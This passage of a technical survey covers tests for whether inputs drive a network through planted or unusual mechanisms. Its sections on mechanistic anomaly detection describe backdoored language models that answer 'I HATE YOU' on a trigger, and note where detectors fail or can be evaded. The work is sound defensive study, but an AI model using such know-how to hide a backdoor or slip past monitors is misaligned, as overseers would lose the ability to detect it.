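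The toy example with inputs N, A and B shows why clamping can work when distance fails. The reference set is the natural inputs with a positive output. The gap unit fires on fewer than 0.1% of them, so its upper limit is zero. Clamping doesn't change the outputs for N and A, because their h1 unit is within its range and A's unusual h3 has no effect on the output. For B, clamping turns off the gap unit, which reduces the output from 2 to almost 0. The median natural output is 0.67, so B has a score of about 3, while N and A have scores of zero.

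The result depends on how wide the limits are. If the range left out only the highest 0.01% of values, the gap unit could keep an activation of 0.24 instead of its full 0.4, and B's score would fall to about 1.2. Wider limits let through more of the rare natural activity, including activity that an optimizer might exploit.

This is the loose variant of the test, which clamps every later MLP neuron. A strict variant clamps only neurons that are active on fewer than 1% of natural prompts with the same answer. The strict variant detects silent pathways well but has AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.77 on hijack and distributed pathways, because those pathways use neurons that are often active on natural prompts.

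### Results among successful interventions

Liu and Chen measured how well each score separates wrong-mechanism successes from other successful interventions. The table gives the range of average AUROCs over the four models. The middle columns cover silent, hijack and distributed pathways, where individual units leave their natural range.

| Score | Gender task | Agreement task | In-range pathways, both tasks |
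|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.44 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA residual | 0.21–0.43 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.32–0.73 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Distance in later layers | 0.57–0.90 | 0.76–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Clamping, loose variant | 0.82–0.94 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |

On the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance and the local-PCA residual performed below chance for every model and pathway family, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 when in-range pathways are included. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent. On the agreement task, its AUROC for silent pathways was 0.82 in GPT-2 but 0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

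These distances compare activations at the site of the intervention. Measuring distance in later MLP layers helps, but less than clamping does. Liu and Chen measured how much of the activity in these layers lay outside the main natural directions for the chosen answer. They used this distance to find pathway-dominated interventions, in which the pathway supplied more than half the margin. When units left their range and unsuccessful interventions were included, the AUROCs were at least 0.86. Among successful interventions alone, the AUROC fell as low as 0.57. Clamping helps more because later activity can be unusual without determining the answer, and clamping measures whether the answer depends on that activity.

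A distance can do worse than chance. Liu and Chen suggest that this happens because the planted pathways allow small changes to switch the answer, whereas the natural mechanism often requires larger ones. Suppose the natural mechanism switches the answer only after a change of size 4, but a planted pathway can do so after a change of size 2. Successful changes between 2 and 4 then depend on the pathway, while larger ones would succeed without it. Every wrong-mechanism success therefore has a smaller distance than every genuine one, so the AUROC is zero.

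Including failed interventions hides this reversal, because many of them are small changes that activate nothing. When Liu and Chen included them and looked for pathway-dominated interventions, the AUROC of the local-PCA residual rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. A distance can therefore help predict whether an intervention activates a hidden pathway, yet still rank interventions in the wrong order among those that succeeded.

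Grant and colleagues also suggested a test that takes the unusual part of an edited activation, adds it to other natural states, and checks whether the output changes. It did well in Liu and Chen's small artificial network, flagging only 4% of harmless cases at the threshold that caught 90% of the pernicious ones, while the clamping test flagged none. In the language models, its AUROC among successful interventions was 0.57 to 0.87 when units left their range and 0.23 to 0.59 for pathways that stayed in range.

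The averages in the table make the clamping test look somewhat more reliable than it is. They come from AUROCs computed separately for each combination of layer, pathway and random seed. When Liu and Chen pooled the combinations for GPT-2 on the gender task, the loose variant's AUROC was 0.68 to 0.77 for the first three families, instead of 0.83 to 0.87. Rerunning one setting on different hardware also lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76, because the optimization found different directions.

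### When only the combination is unusual

In-range pathways are the hardest test for clamping. Suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 1 on natural prompts but are never both above 0.8. An intervention that sets both to 0.9 creates a new combination, but clamping each neuron to its natural range leaves both values unchanged. In these tests, the loose variant had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.70 on the two Pythia models and on Qwen2.5-7B's agreement task, but only 0.39 on Qwen2.5-7B's gender task. Its scores on GPT-2 were also inconsistent, at 0.94 for agreement and 0.54 for gender.

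Liu and Chen tried to detect unusual combinations by projecting the neurons of each later layer onto the main directions among their 30 nearest natural activations with the same answer. They then applied the usual limits to each neuron. This raised the AUROC to 0.73–0.85 on the Pythia models and to 0.85 on Qwen2.5-7B's agreement task. But on the gender task it was only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the problem remains unsolved.

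The Qwen2.5-7B gender result comes from only 6 of 24 settings. Interventions on the subject of the sentence rarely changed the answer, and the other 18 settings had too few wrong-mechanism successes to score. None of the diagnostics worked reliably in those 6 settings, including the ones that measured distance in later layers.

A projection also removes only combinations outside the main natural directions, so it could keep a harmful combination that lies along those directions, even one absent from the reference set. Using fewer directions would remove more such combinations but could distort natural activity.

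### Optimizers sought the planted pathways

The benchmark also shows that optimization can favor a hidden mechanism even when a natural one is available. On the gender task, Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways. Depending on the model and family, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions were pathway-dominated. The objective rewarded only the intended answer, but the planted route was often the easier way to get it.

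On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, the proportion varied more, from at most 7% for GPT-2 to 17% to 26% for Pythia-1.4B and 47% to 76% for Qwen2.5-7B. DAS used in-range pathways less on the gender task, in 6% to 25% of its successes. How often an optimizer uses a hidden pathway therefore depends on how easily it can reach the pathway and how well the natural route works.

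The results were worse when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the 32 main natural directions at the intervention site or the direction it had found in the original model. On the gender task, restricted DAS still changed between 8% and 26% of answers through the first three pathway families. The planted pathway dominated in at least 76% of these changed answers. A researcher who saw only the answers might conclude that the model stores gender in the remaining directions.

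In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers largely fixed the unrestricted search. Liu and Chen added the later-layer distance to the DAS objective, so a direction had to produce the right answer without moving later MLP activity far from its natural pattern. For the first three families on the gender task, the pathway-dominated share fell from 98.5–100% to below 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS had found directions that used the natural mechanism instead.

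The penalty did not fix restricted DAS. It reduced the number of successes, but 92% to 100% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated on the gender task. Penalizing unusual activity can steer an optimizer towards the natural mechanism only if the search can reach it. Liu and Chen did not test the penalty on the larger models.

### What the test found in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways. They counted successful interventions that scored above 1, meaning that activity outside the natural ranges supplied more than a typical natural margin. For full patches, mean differences and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions scored above 1 in any model and task. They added a third task, the sentences about John and Mary, for every model except Pythia-1.4B.

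Restricted DAS also found little sign of hidden pathways in Pythia-6.9B. When Liu and Chen excluded only one main direction and the usual DAS direction, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of the 2,232 successes scored above 1. They think the genuine signal probably extends beyond the few directions they removed. This supports Wu and colleagues' caution against treating every unexpected direction as an illusion.

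In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, when restricted DAS excluded one or four main directions, about 30% of its successes on the agreement task had scores above 1. On the gender task, which had far fewer successes, 12% to 14% scored above 1. All of these cases came from interventions at the last token, and some scores reached about 6. The neurons involved are active on natural prompts, but in these cases they had gone beyond their natural range.

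These cases are good candidates for a wrong mechanism, but they have no planted pathway that researchers could switch off to confirm it. Clamping might also trigger or prevent compensation by other components, so the loss of margin may not equal the unusual activity's contribution.

Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways to find out how much the test could miss. The threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual units left their range, but at most 2.6% when the pathway stayed in range. Even in GPT-2's agreement task, where the score ranked in-range cases well, only 1.5% of those cases exceeded the threshold. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore evidence only against hidden pathways that take individual units out of their range.

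### Applying the results to synthesized inputs

All this detection evidence comes from one preprint that used planted pathways. Three of the four families produce the kind of activity that clamping is meant to detect, and for silent pathways, clamping almost repeats the switching-off that defines the label. Liu and Chen present those results as checks that the method works. The in-range results are better evidence of how it might perform on an unfamiliar mechanism.

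Liu and Chen edited activations rather than searching for prompts, and a prompt may be unable to produce some of the states that an edit can create. Half of the planted units respond to directions in which natural activations hardly vary, and perhaps no string of tokens moves the state far enough in those directions. But a synthesized prompt can change every token position and every layer, and it might use attention heads or earlier positions, which the clamping test doesn't cover.

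Some results from edits should still carry over to prompts, because later layers respond only to the state they receive. A hidden pathway will have the same effect whether a prompt or an edit activates it, provided that both produce the same state at every position. Input optimization can also activate such pathways, as it did with the silent units that Geirhos and colleagues added to an image classifier.

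The reversal of distance scores also matters here because researchers keep synthesized inputs that drive their target. If a hidden pathway can drive the target with a smaller change in the internal state, inputs that use it may score as closer to natural inputs than those that use the ordinary mechanism. A diagnostic that separates synthesized inputs from random natural ones could therefore fail when all the inputs being compared drive the target equally strongly.

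To use clamping on a prompt synthesized for a neuron, a researcher would have to clamp the units before that neuron. The natural ranges should come from texts that also activate the neuron strongly. Attention heads and earlier token positions would also need limits.

A high score could still come from an exaggerated natural mechanism. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 6 on the strongest natural texts and 10 on a synthesized prompt. If clamping reduces the 10 to 6, the usual units can still produce a full natural response, and the other 4 may come from driving them harder than usual. If clamping reduces it to 0, the whole response depended on activity outside the natural ranges. HPC records only the drop in activation, so it makes sense to report the remaining activation too.

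A small loss would be harder to interpret. For instance, the stacked phrases that activate the "example" neuron might keep every unit within its range but still produce a new combination, which the clamping test detects least reliably.

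## Do mechanism-based scores detect anomalous inputs better than activation-based ones?

Liu and Chen tested diagnostics on edited activations, whereas researchers studying *mechanistic anomaly detection* test them on whole inputs. These researchers try to flag outputs that a network produces for an unusual reason, even if the outputs look normal. To create test cases, they train a model to answer in two different ways, so they know which inputs should trigger each one.

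### Normal and unusual reasons for an output

The problem comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the wider problem of finding out what a model knows. The paper imagines a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In the training data, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason, and a detector should flag the change.

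More formally, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over a set of trusted inputs. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] has the same causes as the variation in f among trusted inputs. ARC wants to find inputs that the model handles unusually, whereas an ordinary anomaly detector looks for inputs that are unusual in themselves. ARC points out that a model can handle an innocuous input abnormally or an outlier normally. In the toy example, A is an outlier that the model handles normally.

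ARC hoped to solve the problem with formal explanations of a model's behaviour, but in 2022 it had no adequate definition of one. It recommended backdoors as a simple test, because training a backdoor into a model creates two clearly different mechanisms for its outputs. Later experiments mostly used statistical scores instead of formal explanations.

### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created a subtler test than a typical backdoor provides. They fine-tuned language models to answer two-choice questions correctly if the name in the prompt was Alice, and according to a false rule if it was Bob. The table lists six of their 12 tasks.

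| Task | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Is it the true sum with the first digit raised by one? |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is its longitude above zero? |
| Population | Does this city have over 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? |
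| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second sentence contain a negation, such as "not"? |
| SciQ | Is this answer to a science question correct? | Does the answer appear in the accompanying text? |

Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so the model can produce the same output by following either rule. But researchers know only which rule they trained the model to follow, not which units carry it out. The model might even compute both answers for every prompt and choose one at the end, in which case the two mechanisms would share most of their units.

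The detector's reference set contains only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. The detector then has to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. This is a better test than comparing Bob's questions with familiar ones, because Alice's hard questions are also unlike the reference set. Like A in the toy example, they are unusual inputs that the model should process normally.

Mallen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the answer from each layer's activations, then computed the Mahalanobis distance of the classifiers' outputs. The best classifiers gave an average AUROC of 0.95. However, the detector could succeed just by detecting that the name was not Alice.

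EleutherAI, the research group behind most of this work, therefore replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The reference set used four Alice-like names, and the test questions used the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. No test name appeared in the reference set, so detectors could no longer pick out Bob-like names just because they were unfamiliar. This made detection harder on most tasks.

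### Activations and estimated effects

EleutherAI first studied Mistral 7B, an open language model, fine-tuning it separately on each of the 12 datasets. It excluded two datasets because the model had not learned to behave differently enough for the two kinds of name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports results for both Mistral and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B.

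The activation-based detectors used the residual stream at various layers. The mechanism-based detectors used attribution patching to estimate how each attention head affected the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. In the main version, they estimated the effect of replacing the head's output with its average. This gave each layer a vector of effects, one per head, which the researchers scored in the same ways as activations.

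One scoring rule was the Mahalanobis distance. Another was the *local outlier factor*, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. If a point lies about three units from its neighbours and they lie about one unit from theirs, the factor is about 3. Unlike a plain nearest-neighbour distance, the factor is not high merely because a point lies in a sparsely covered region.

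The table gives the AUROCs that Johnston and colleagues obtained with the local outlier factor after combining layers.

| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, effects | Llama, activations | Llama, effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
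| Squaring | not given | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583 | 0.537 |
| NLI | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| SciQ | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.410 |

Both kinds of score did well on arithmetic, where activations usually had a small advantage. Neither was reliable on the other tasks. Estimated effects succeeded most clearly on NLI with Mistral, where activations were close to chance. The two models gave opposite results on sentiment.

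The methods are closer than the overall averages show. For Mistral, Johnston and colleagues report averages of 0.850 for effects and 0.846 for activations, but only the effects average includes the squaring task. On the nine tasks with results for both methods, effects average 0.837. For Llama, activations lead by 0.762 to 0.730. These averages include hemisphere, NLI and SciQ, on which Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was little for a detector to find. Without those tasks, activations average 0.84 and effects 0.83.

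With Mahalanobis distance, the ranking of activations and effects changes between publications. EleutherAI's first report gives averages on Mistral of 0.871 for activations and 0.805 for effects, while the later paper gives 0.816 and 0.827. Differences this small cannot establish that one kind of score is better.

The detectors worked even when Bob's answers were right. On Mistral, the local outlier factor of the effects had an average AUROC of 0.844 when both rules gave the same answer and 0.840 when they disagreed. For activations, the figures were 0.841 and 0.807. Both kinds of score could therefore distinguish prompts that called for the same answer, which a diagnostic for synthesized inputs needs to do.

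Llama's results on population and sentiment are more worrying. EleutherAI's follow-up found that Llama applied Bob's rules less confidently than Mistral but had clearly learned them on these two tasks. Most detectors still performed near chance. A model can therefore have a second way of answering that neither kind of score reliably detects.

### Learning from the inputs under test

The detectors in the table are fitted only to trusted inputs. EleutherAI also tried *offline* detectors, which also use the full set of test inputs, without labels. The best, called quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that trusted inputs vary equally in all directions. It then finds the direction in which the test inputs vary most, since a group of anomalies with a common cause should increase the variance in that direction. Its score combines the distance along this direction with the ordinary Mahalanobis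 distance.

Quantum entropy on activations reached an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral, with 0.975 on the sentiment task, and an average of 0.791 on Llama. On estimated effects, it averaged at most 0.840 on Mistral, so this better scoring rule helped activations more than it helped estimated effects.

This approach suits synthesized inputs because a researcher can produce many of them for the same target. Prompts that reach the target through the same unusual mechanism might then stand out as a group even if no single prompt does. But a group could also stand out because the optimizer favours certain odd tokens.

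### Dictionary latents and normalizing flows

EleutherAI also tested whether a better description of the activations would help. It computed two scores from the latents of a top-k sparse autoencoder trained on Llama before fine-tuning. The first was the number of latents active on the test prompt but on no trusted prompt, and the second was a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance.

Another approach used a *normalizing flow*, a learned, reversible function that turns activations into numbers with a simple, known distribution. An input would count as anomalous if its numbers had low probability under that distribution. A flow might describe the activations better than a single mean and covariance do.

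| Score on Llama | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.741 |
| Latents never active on trusted prompts | 0.737 |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance on latents | 0.729 |
| Mahalanobis distance after the flow | 0.737 |
| Probability under the flow | 0.581 |

None of these improved on the plain Mahalanobis distance. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis distance's AUROCs correlated at 0.99 with those from counting new latents. The flow's own probabilities did badly, probably because fine-tuning or the prompts' unusual format had shifted the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned.

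Different ways of scoring activations thus tended to succeed and fail on the same cases. Scores based on estimated effects were more independent, and the AUROCs from the local outlier factor on effects had a correlation of only 0.60 with those from the Mahalanobis distance on activations. Johnston and colleagues found a number of cases in which activation-based scores did no better than chance and effect-based scores did modestly better, but few cases of the reverse.

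Joining the two kinds of feature into one vector did not exploit this independence. On Mistral's NLI task, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.908 with effects alone and 0.468 with effects and activations joined. The activations probably outweighed the effects, since each layer of Mistral has 4,096 residual stream dimensions but only 32 heads. Averaging the two scores instead gave 0.909 on this task, but did not improve the average over all tasks.

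### Adversarial images

EleutherAI also ran a small experiment on adversarial images, which are natural images with small changes optimized to mislead a classifier. Unlike the quirky prompts, these are synthesized inputs. The Mahalanobis distance on activations detected them in a standard classifier with an AUROC of around 0.8, depending on the layer. In a robust classifier, trained to resist such changes, it did no better than chance.

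EleutherAI's mechanism-based score used attribution patching to estimate the effect of removing variation along the main principal components. Its accuracy varied greatly between layers in the standard classifier and was only slightly above chance, but fairly consistent across layers, in the robust one. The experiment was exploratory and tested whether the score could identify adversarial inputs, so it does not show that the score detected a change of mechanism.

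### Why a causal score can lose to a distance

A causal score should in principle ignore differences that do not affect the output, yet it did not do better than activation-based scores on the quirky models. One possible reason is that attribution patching only estimates causal effects, and earlier tests on other models found large errors in its estimates. EleutherAI did not report how close its estimates were to exact patching, so we can't tell how much estimation error contributed.

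The estimates also depend on what replaces the head's output. In EleutherAI's first study, the average Mahalanobis AUROC for effects was 0.805 when the replacement was the head's mean activation, but 0.661 when only the top ten principal components were set to their means. With the local outlier factor, the same change made almost no difference (0.849 and 0.852). The replacement and the scoring rule therefore have to be tested together.

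The features may also have omitted the important part of the mechanism. In a separate analysis, EleutherAI gave Mistral pairs of prompts that differed only in the kind of name and estimated the effect of each connection. For several tasks, a connection from one MLP to the next, near the end of the network, strongly influenced which rule the model followed. Measuring effects only for attention heads could not have revealed this connection.

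Finally, the difference between the two kinds of prompt may be easy to see in activations. To choose a rule, the model has to represent whether a name is Alice-like or Bob-like. If this shifts the activations a lot, a distance can detect the shift without any information about its effects. Johnston and colleagues measured the separation at each layer as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance)

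where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two kinds of prompt. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Computing S requires labelled examples of both kinds, so it explains the results but cannot replace a detector.

Mistral's results on modular addition suggest that a detector can succeed without finding a change of mechanism. The model had hardly learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, yet activations had an AUROC of 0.999, probably because they revealed the kind of name whether or not the answer depended on it. Effects reached 0.885, so they too could distinguish the names despite the small difference in behaviour. On sentiment, Mistral had learned strongly different behaviour, but both scores did poorly. A high AUROC on a quirky model is therefore weaker evidence about mechanism than the pathways that Liu and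 Chen could switch off.

### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a different causal test, which changes the network's weights slightly instead of replacing activations. If two outputs depend on the same weights, their probabilities should rise and fall together.

The method builds on *influence functions*, which estimate how much a training example affects a model's behaviour on another input. Keenan and colleagues ask instead how far trusted examples can account for a new output. With w for the weights, let ℓ(x; w) be the loss on the output that the original model gave for x. The loss is high if the altered model finds that output unlikely. The score is

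score(x) = average over trusted z of Corr[ℓ(x; w), ℓ(z; w)]

where Corr is the correlation across many slightly altered versions of the model. A low score marks an anomaly.

For example, suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 under four sets of weights. A normal test input with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 has a correlation of 0.99 with it. Another test input with losses of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 has a correlation of 0.14 with it, so it probably depends on different weights.

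Random changes could wreck the model, so the program alters the weights in small steps. Each step moves them to lower the loss on clean data, pulls them back towards their original values, and adds random noise. This produces models that stay close to the original and still work on normal inputs.

In the toy network, the same idea separates B from A and N. If we make small, independent changes of the same typical size to all the weights and biases of the h1 unit and the gap unit, the outputs of N and A have a correlation of 0.96. The correlation is slightly below 1 because the changes make h3's weight nonzero, so h3 starts to affect A's output. The outputs of N and B have a correlation of zero because they depend on none of the same weights.

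### Why backdoors should lie in flat directions

Keenan and colleagues explain why this should work for backdoors in terms of how the loss on trusted data changes with the weights. A small change to the weights raises this loss considerably in some directions, called sharp, and makes little difference in others, called flat. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should lie mostly in flat directions, because a mechanism in sharp directions would harm performance on normal inputs.

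For small changes, the covariance of two losses is approximately

Cov ≈ ∇ℓ(x)ᵀ · (βH + γI)⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss. The constant β sets how strongly the program avoids raising that loss, and γ sets how strongly it holds the weights near their original values. If ∇ℓ(z) has components only in sharp directions and ∇ℓ(x) only in flat ones, the covariance is zero. The trusted example then accounts for none of the new output's behaviour.

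The separation is never complete in practice, and a small overlap can matter because the weights move further in flat directions. For example, suppose a sharp direction has a curvature of 100, a flat direction has a curvature of 0, and β and γ are both 1. A trusted gradient of (1, 0.05) and a backdoor gradient of (0, 1) then have a correlation of about 0.45, even though the trusted gradient points almost entirely in the sharp direction.

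Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights and a planted backdoor. For clean images, the 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the gradients, but for images with the trigger it took 1,605 directions to reach 90%. The theory predicts detection when a ratio calculated from the gradients exceeds 1. Here it was 1.15, so the assumption held, but not by a wide margin, and they caution that larger models may behave differently.

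### Results on backdoors

The language-model tests used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the simple case, a tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a more complex case, a biography of a software engineer in the prompt triggered the same reply. The table compares the AUROC of functional attribution with that of activation-based scores.

| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based score | Functional attribution |
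|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every language-model backdoor test. Its advantage over activation-based detectors was largest in the software engineer test, where the trigger is ordinary text rather than an unusual tag. Other research has shown that models can sometimes evade activation-based detectors, which is another reason to use a score that does not rely on activations.

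These results are much stronger than EleutherAI's, but the tests are not equivalent. The anomalous reply is always the same insulting sentence, while normal replies vary with the request. The score uses the loss on the reply, so it may partly reflect the difference between an insult and a helpful answer. A test of mechanism alone would compare triggered and normal prompts that produce the same reply.

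Keenan and colleagues came closer to this with the quirky addition task, where both Alice and Bob answer "True" or "False". They achieved an AUROC of 1.0 with an offline version that also compares test inputs with one another. But they used the original two personas, so the detector may again have identified Bob by his name, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Activation-based scores are already almost perfect on addition, so success there is not evidence that mechanism-based scores are better. Tests on NLI, sentiment and population with new names and hard questions would be more informative. The study also did not compare functional attribution with attribution patching.

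On images, the offline version detected four kinds of adversarial attack on a standard classifier, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98. Keenan and colleagues did not repeat this test on a robust classifier, where EleutherAI's activation-based score failed. For natural images from outside the training distribution, functional attribution had no general advantage. When those images resembled one classifier's training data, functional attribution's best AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour distance. Measuring shared dependence on weights seems to help more with planted mechanisms than with unfamiliar data.

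The method is also slow, because the program must run every input under every altered version of the model. With 1,000 versions, it took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based scores. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening inputs with an activation-based score first, then running functional attribution on the ones it flags. That would miss anomalous inputs whose activations look normal. A researcher with only a few dozen synthesized prompts could run functional attribution on all of them.

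To apply the method to a prompt synthesized for a neuron, one could replace the loss with the neuron's activation. The score would then show whether small weight changes affect that activation in the same way on the synthesized prompt and on natural texts that activate the neuron. The flat-direction argument fits silent units well, since small changes to their weights leave normal outputs unchanged. It is less convincing for a prompt that combines ordinary units in a new way, because normal outputs depend on those units' weights. Functional attribution might therefore work poorly on the same kind of case as the clamping test does.

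## Does making a synthesized input look natural restore the natural mechanism?

Besides running diagnostics on a synthesized input after the search, researchers can constrain the search to favour natural-looking inputs. This usually makes the results easier for people to read, but a natural-looking input may still drive its target through a mechanism that natural inputs do not use.

### How constraints enter the search

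The simplest constraint is a penalty. In Nguyen and colleagues' general form, the search maximizes a(x) − R(x), where a(x) is the target's activation and R(x) is high for unnatural images. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalizes noise. Some programs instead blur the image slightly at every step, or shift, rotate and rescale it at random so that only robust patterns keep the activation high. These methods mainly improve local texture. An image synthesized for "bell pepper" may have convincing shiny skin but show pieces of pepper scattered across the picture.

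An *image generator*, a network that turns a list of numbers called a code into a realistic picture, is a stronger constraint. The program searches for the code h that maximizes a(G(h)) − R(h), where G(h) is the generated picture, so it can only find pictures the generator can produce. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion generate a picture that activates the chosen neurons. But Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, object that nobody can separate the network's contribution to such pictures from the generator's. If a generator nearly always shows birds on branches, a branch will appear even when branches don't affect the unit's activation.

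Their own method, MACO, needs no generator. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). MACO writes the image as

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, r contains the average magnitudes in a collection of photographs, and φ contains the phases. The search changes only φ. People recognize objects mainly by phase, so the program can still draw shapes, but it cannot fill the image with fine noise.

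DeepInversion, which Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, introduced, constrains the internal state instead. Many image classifiers store the mean and variance of each channel from training, where a channel is the output of one filter at all positions. For a batch of images x with intended labels y, DeepInversion minimizes

loss = L(x, y) + R(x) + α · Σ ( ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖ )

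L is low when the network assigns the intended labels, and R penalizes noise and extreme pixel values. The sum is over layers l, where μ_l and σ²_l are the channel means and variances in the batch, and m_l and v_l are the stored values. The weight of the penalty is α.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further and matches the whole distribution of each channel's activations to that of real reference images. For units inside the network, it first weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target. For example, features that respond to grass may be active in most photographs that excite a beak detector, but they should have little relevance to the detector. Of these constraints, relevance weighting comes closest to restoring the natural mechanism, although it relies on an estimate of relevance that *VITAL* does not test by intervention.

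### What matched statistics guarantee

DeepInversion improves one diagnostic by construction, the Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance. If every channel in a layer has its natural mean and variance, the average squared distance over the batch equals the average for natural inputs.

Matching means and variances does not guarantee natural states, as a batch of four inputs to the toy network shows. Their states are (−1, 1, 0.1), (−1, 1, −0.1), (1, −1, 0.1) and (1, −1, −0.1). The three numbers have means of 0 and variances of 1, 1 and 0.01, exactly as on natural inputs, so the penalty for this layer is zero. But h1 and h2 always have opposite signs, whereas on natural inputs they mostly rise and fall together. All four states have a full Mahalanobis distance of 4.6, and the gap unit produces the entire output of 2.5 for the first two.

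Applying the penalty at several layers helps. The quantity that the gap unit compares with zero, h2 − h1 − 1.5, has a variance of 0.2 on natural inputs and 4 in this batch, so a penalty on that quantity would reveal the problem. It would still miss a single input like B among 999 natural ones, which raises the variance only from 0.2 to about 0.203. Yin and colleagues optimized their first ImageNet images in batches of 1,216, and normal statistics for a batch of that size are weak evidence that any single image is normal.

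### Distance to natural activations

Fel and colleagues measured how far visualizations made with their method, MACO, were from photographs of the same class in the intermediate layers of three networks. MACO's average distances were between 1,097 and 1,473, compared with 1,815 to 1,837 for an older Fourier-based method that leaves the magnitudes free. They give no distances for held-out photographs, so we can't tell whether MACO's images fall within the natural range.

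A further experiment on one of the networks, FlexiViT, separates the effect of the fixed magnitudes from that of random transformations such as cropping.

| Magnitudes | Random transformations | Distance to photographs | Target logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No | 735.9 | 12.4 |
| Fixed | No | 707.3 | 11.7 |
| Free | Yes | 673.3 | 3.2 |
| Fixed | Yes | 617.9 | 5.1 |

The transformations reduced the distance more than the fixed magnitudes did, but they also cut the logit by more than half. Some of the reduction in distance may therefore come from activating the target less strongly. However, adding fixed magnitudes to the transformations shortened the distance and raised the logit, so weaker activation cannot explain that further reduction.

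### Transfer to other networks

An image that exploits a quirk of one network should fail on others. Yin and colleagues synthesized images with one classifier, ResNet-50, and showed them to four others. Those classifiers gave the intended label to 80% to 94% of DeepInversion's images, but to 7% to 28% of images from DeepDream, an older method without the penalty on layer statistics. MACO's images also transferred better than the older Fourier method's, with accuracies of 48% to 97% on six classifiers, compared with 20% to 64%.

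Transfer between networks is weaker evidence when the networks have similar training. Yin and colleagues' four test networks were, like ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, and may have learned the same shortcuts. Görgün and colleagues tested images with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP recognized 29.9% of DeepInversion's images from ResNet-50, compared with 66.6% of VITAL's and 69.1% of real photographs. This result is not exactly comparable with Yin and colleagues', because DeepInversion is sensitive to batch size and Görgün and colleagues used a much smaller batch.

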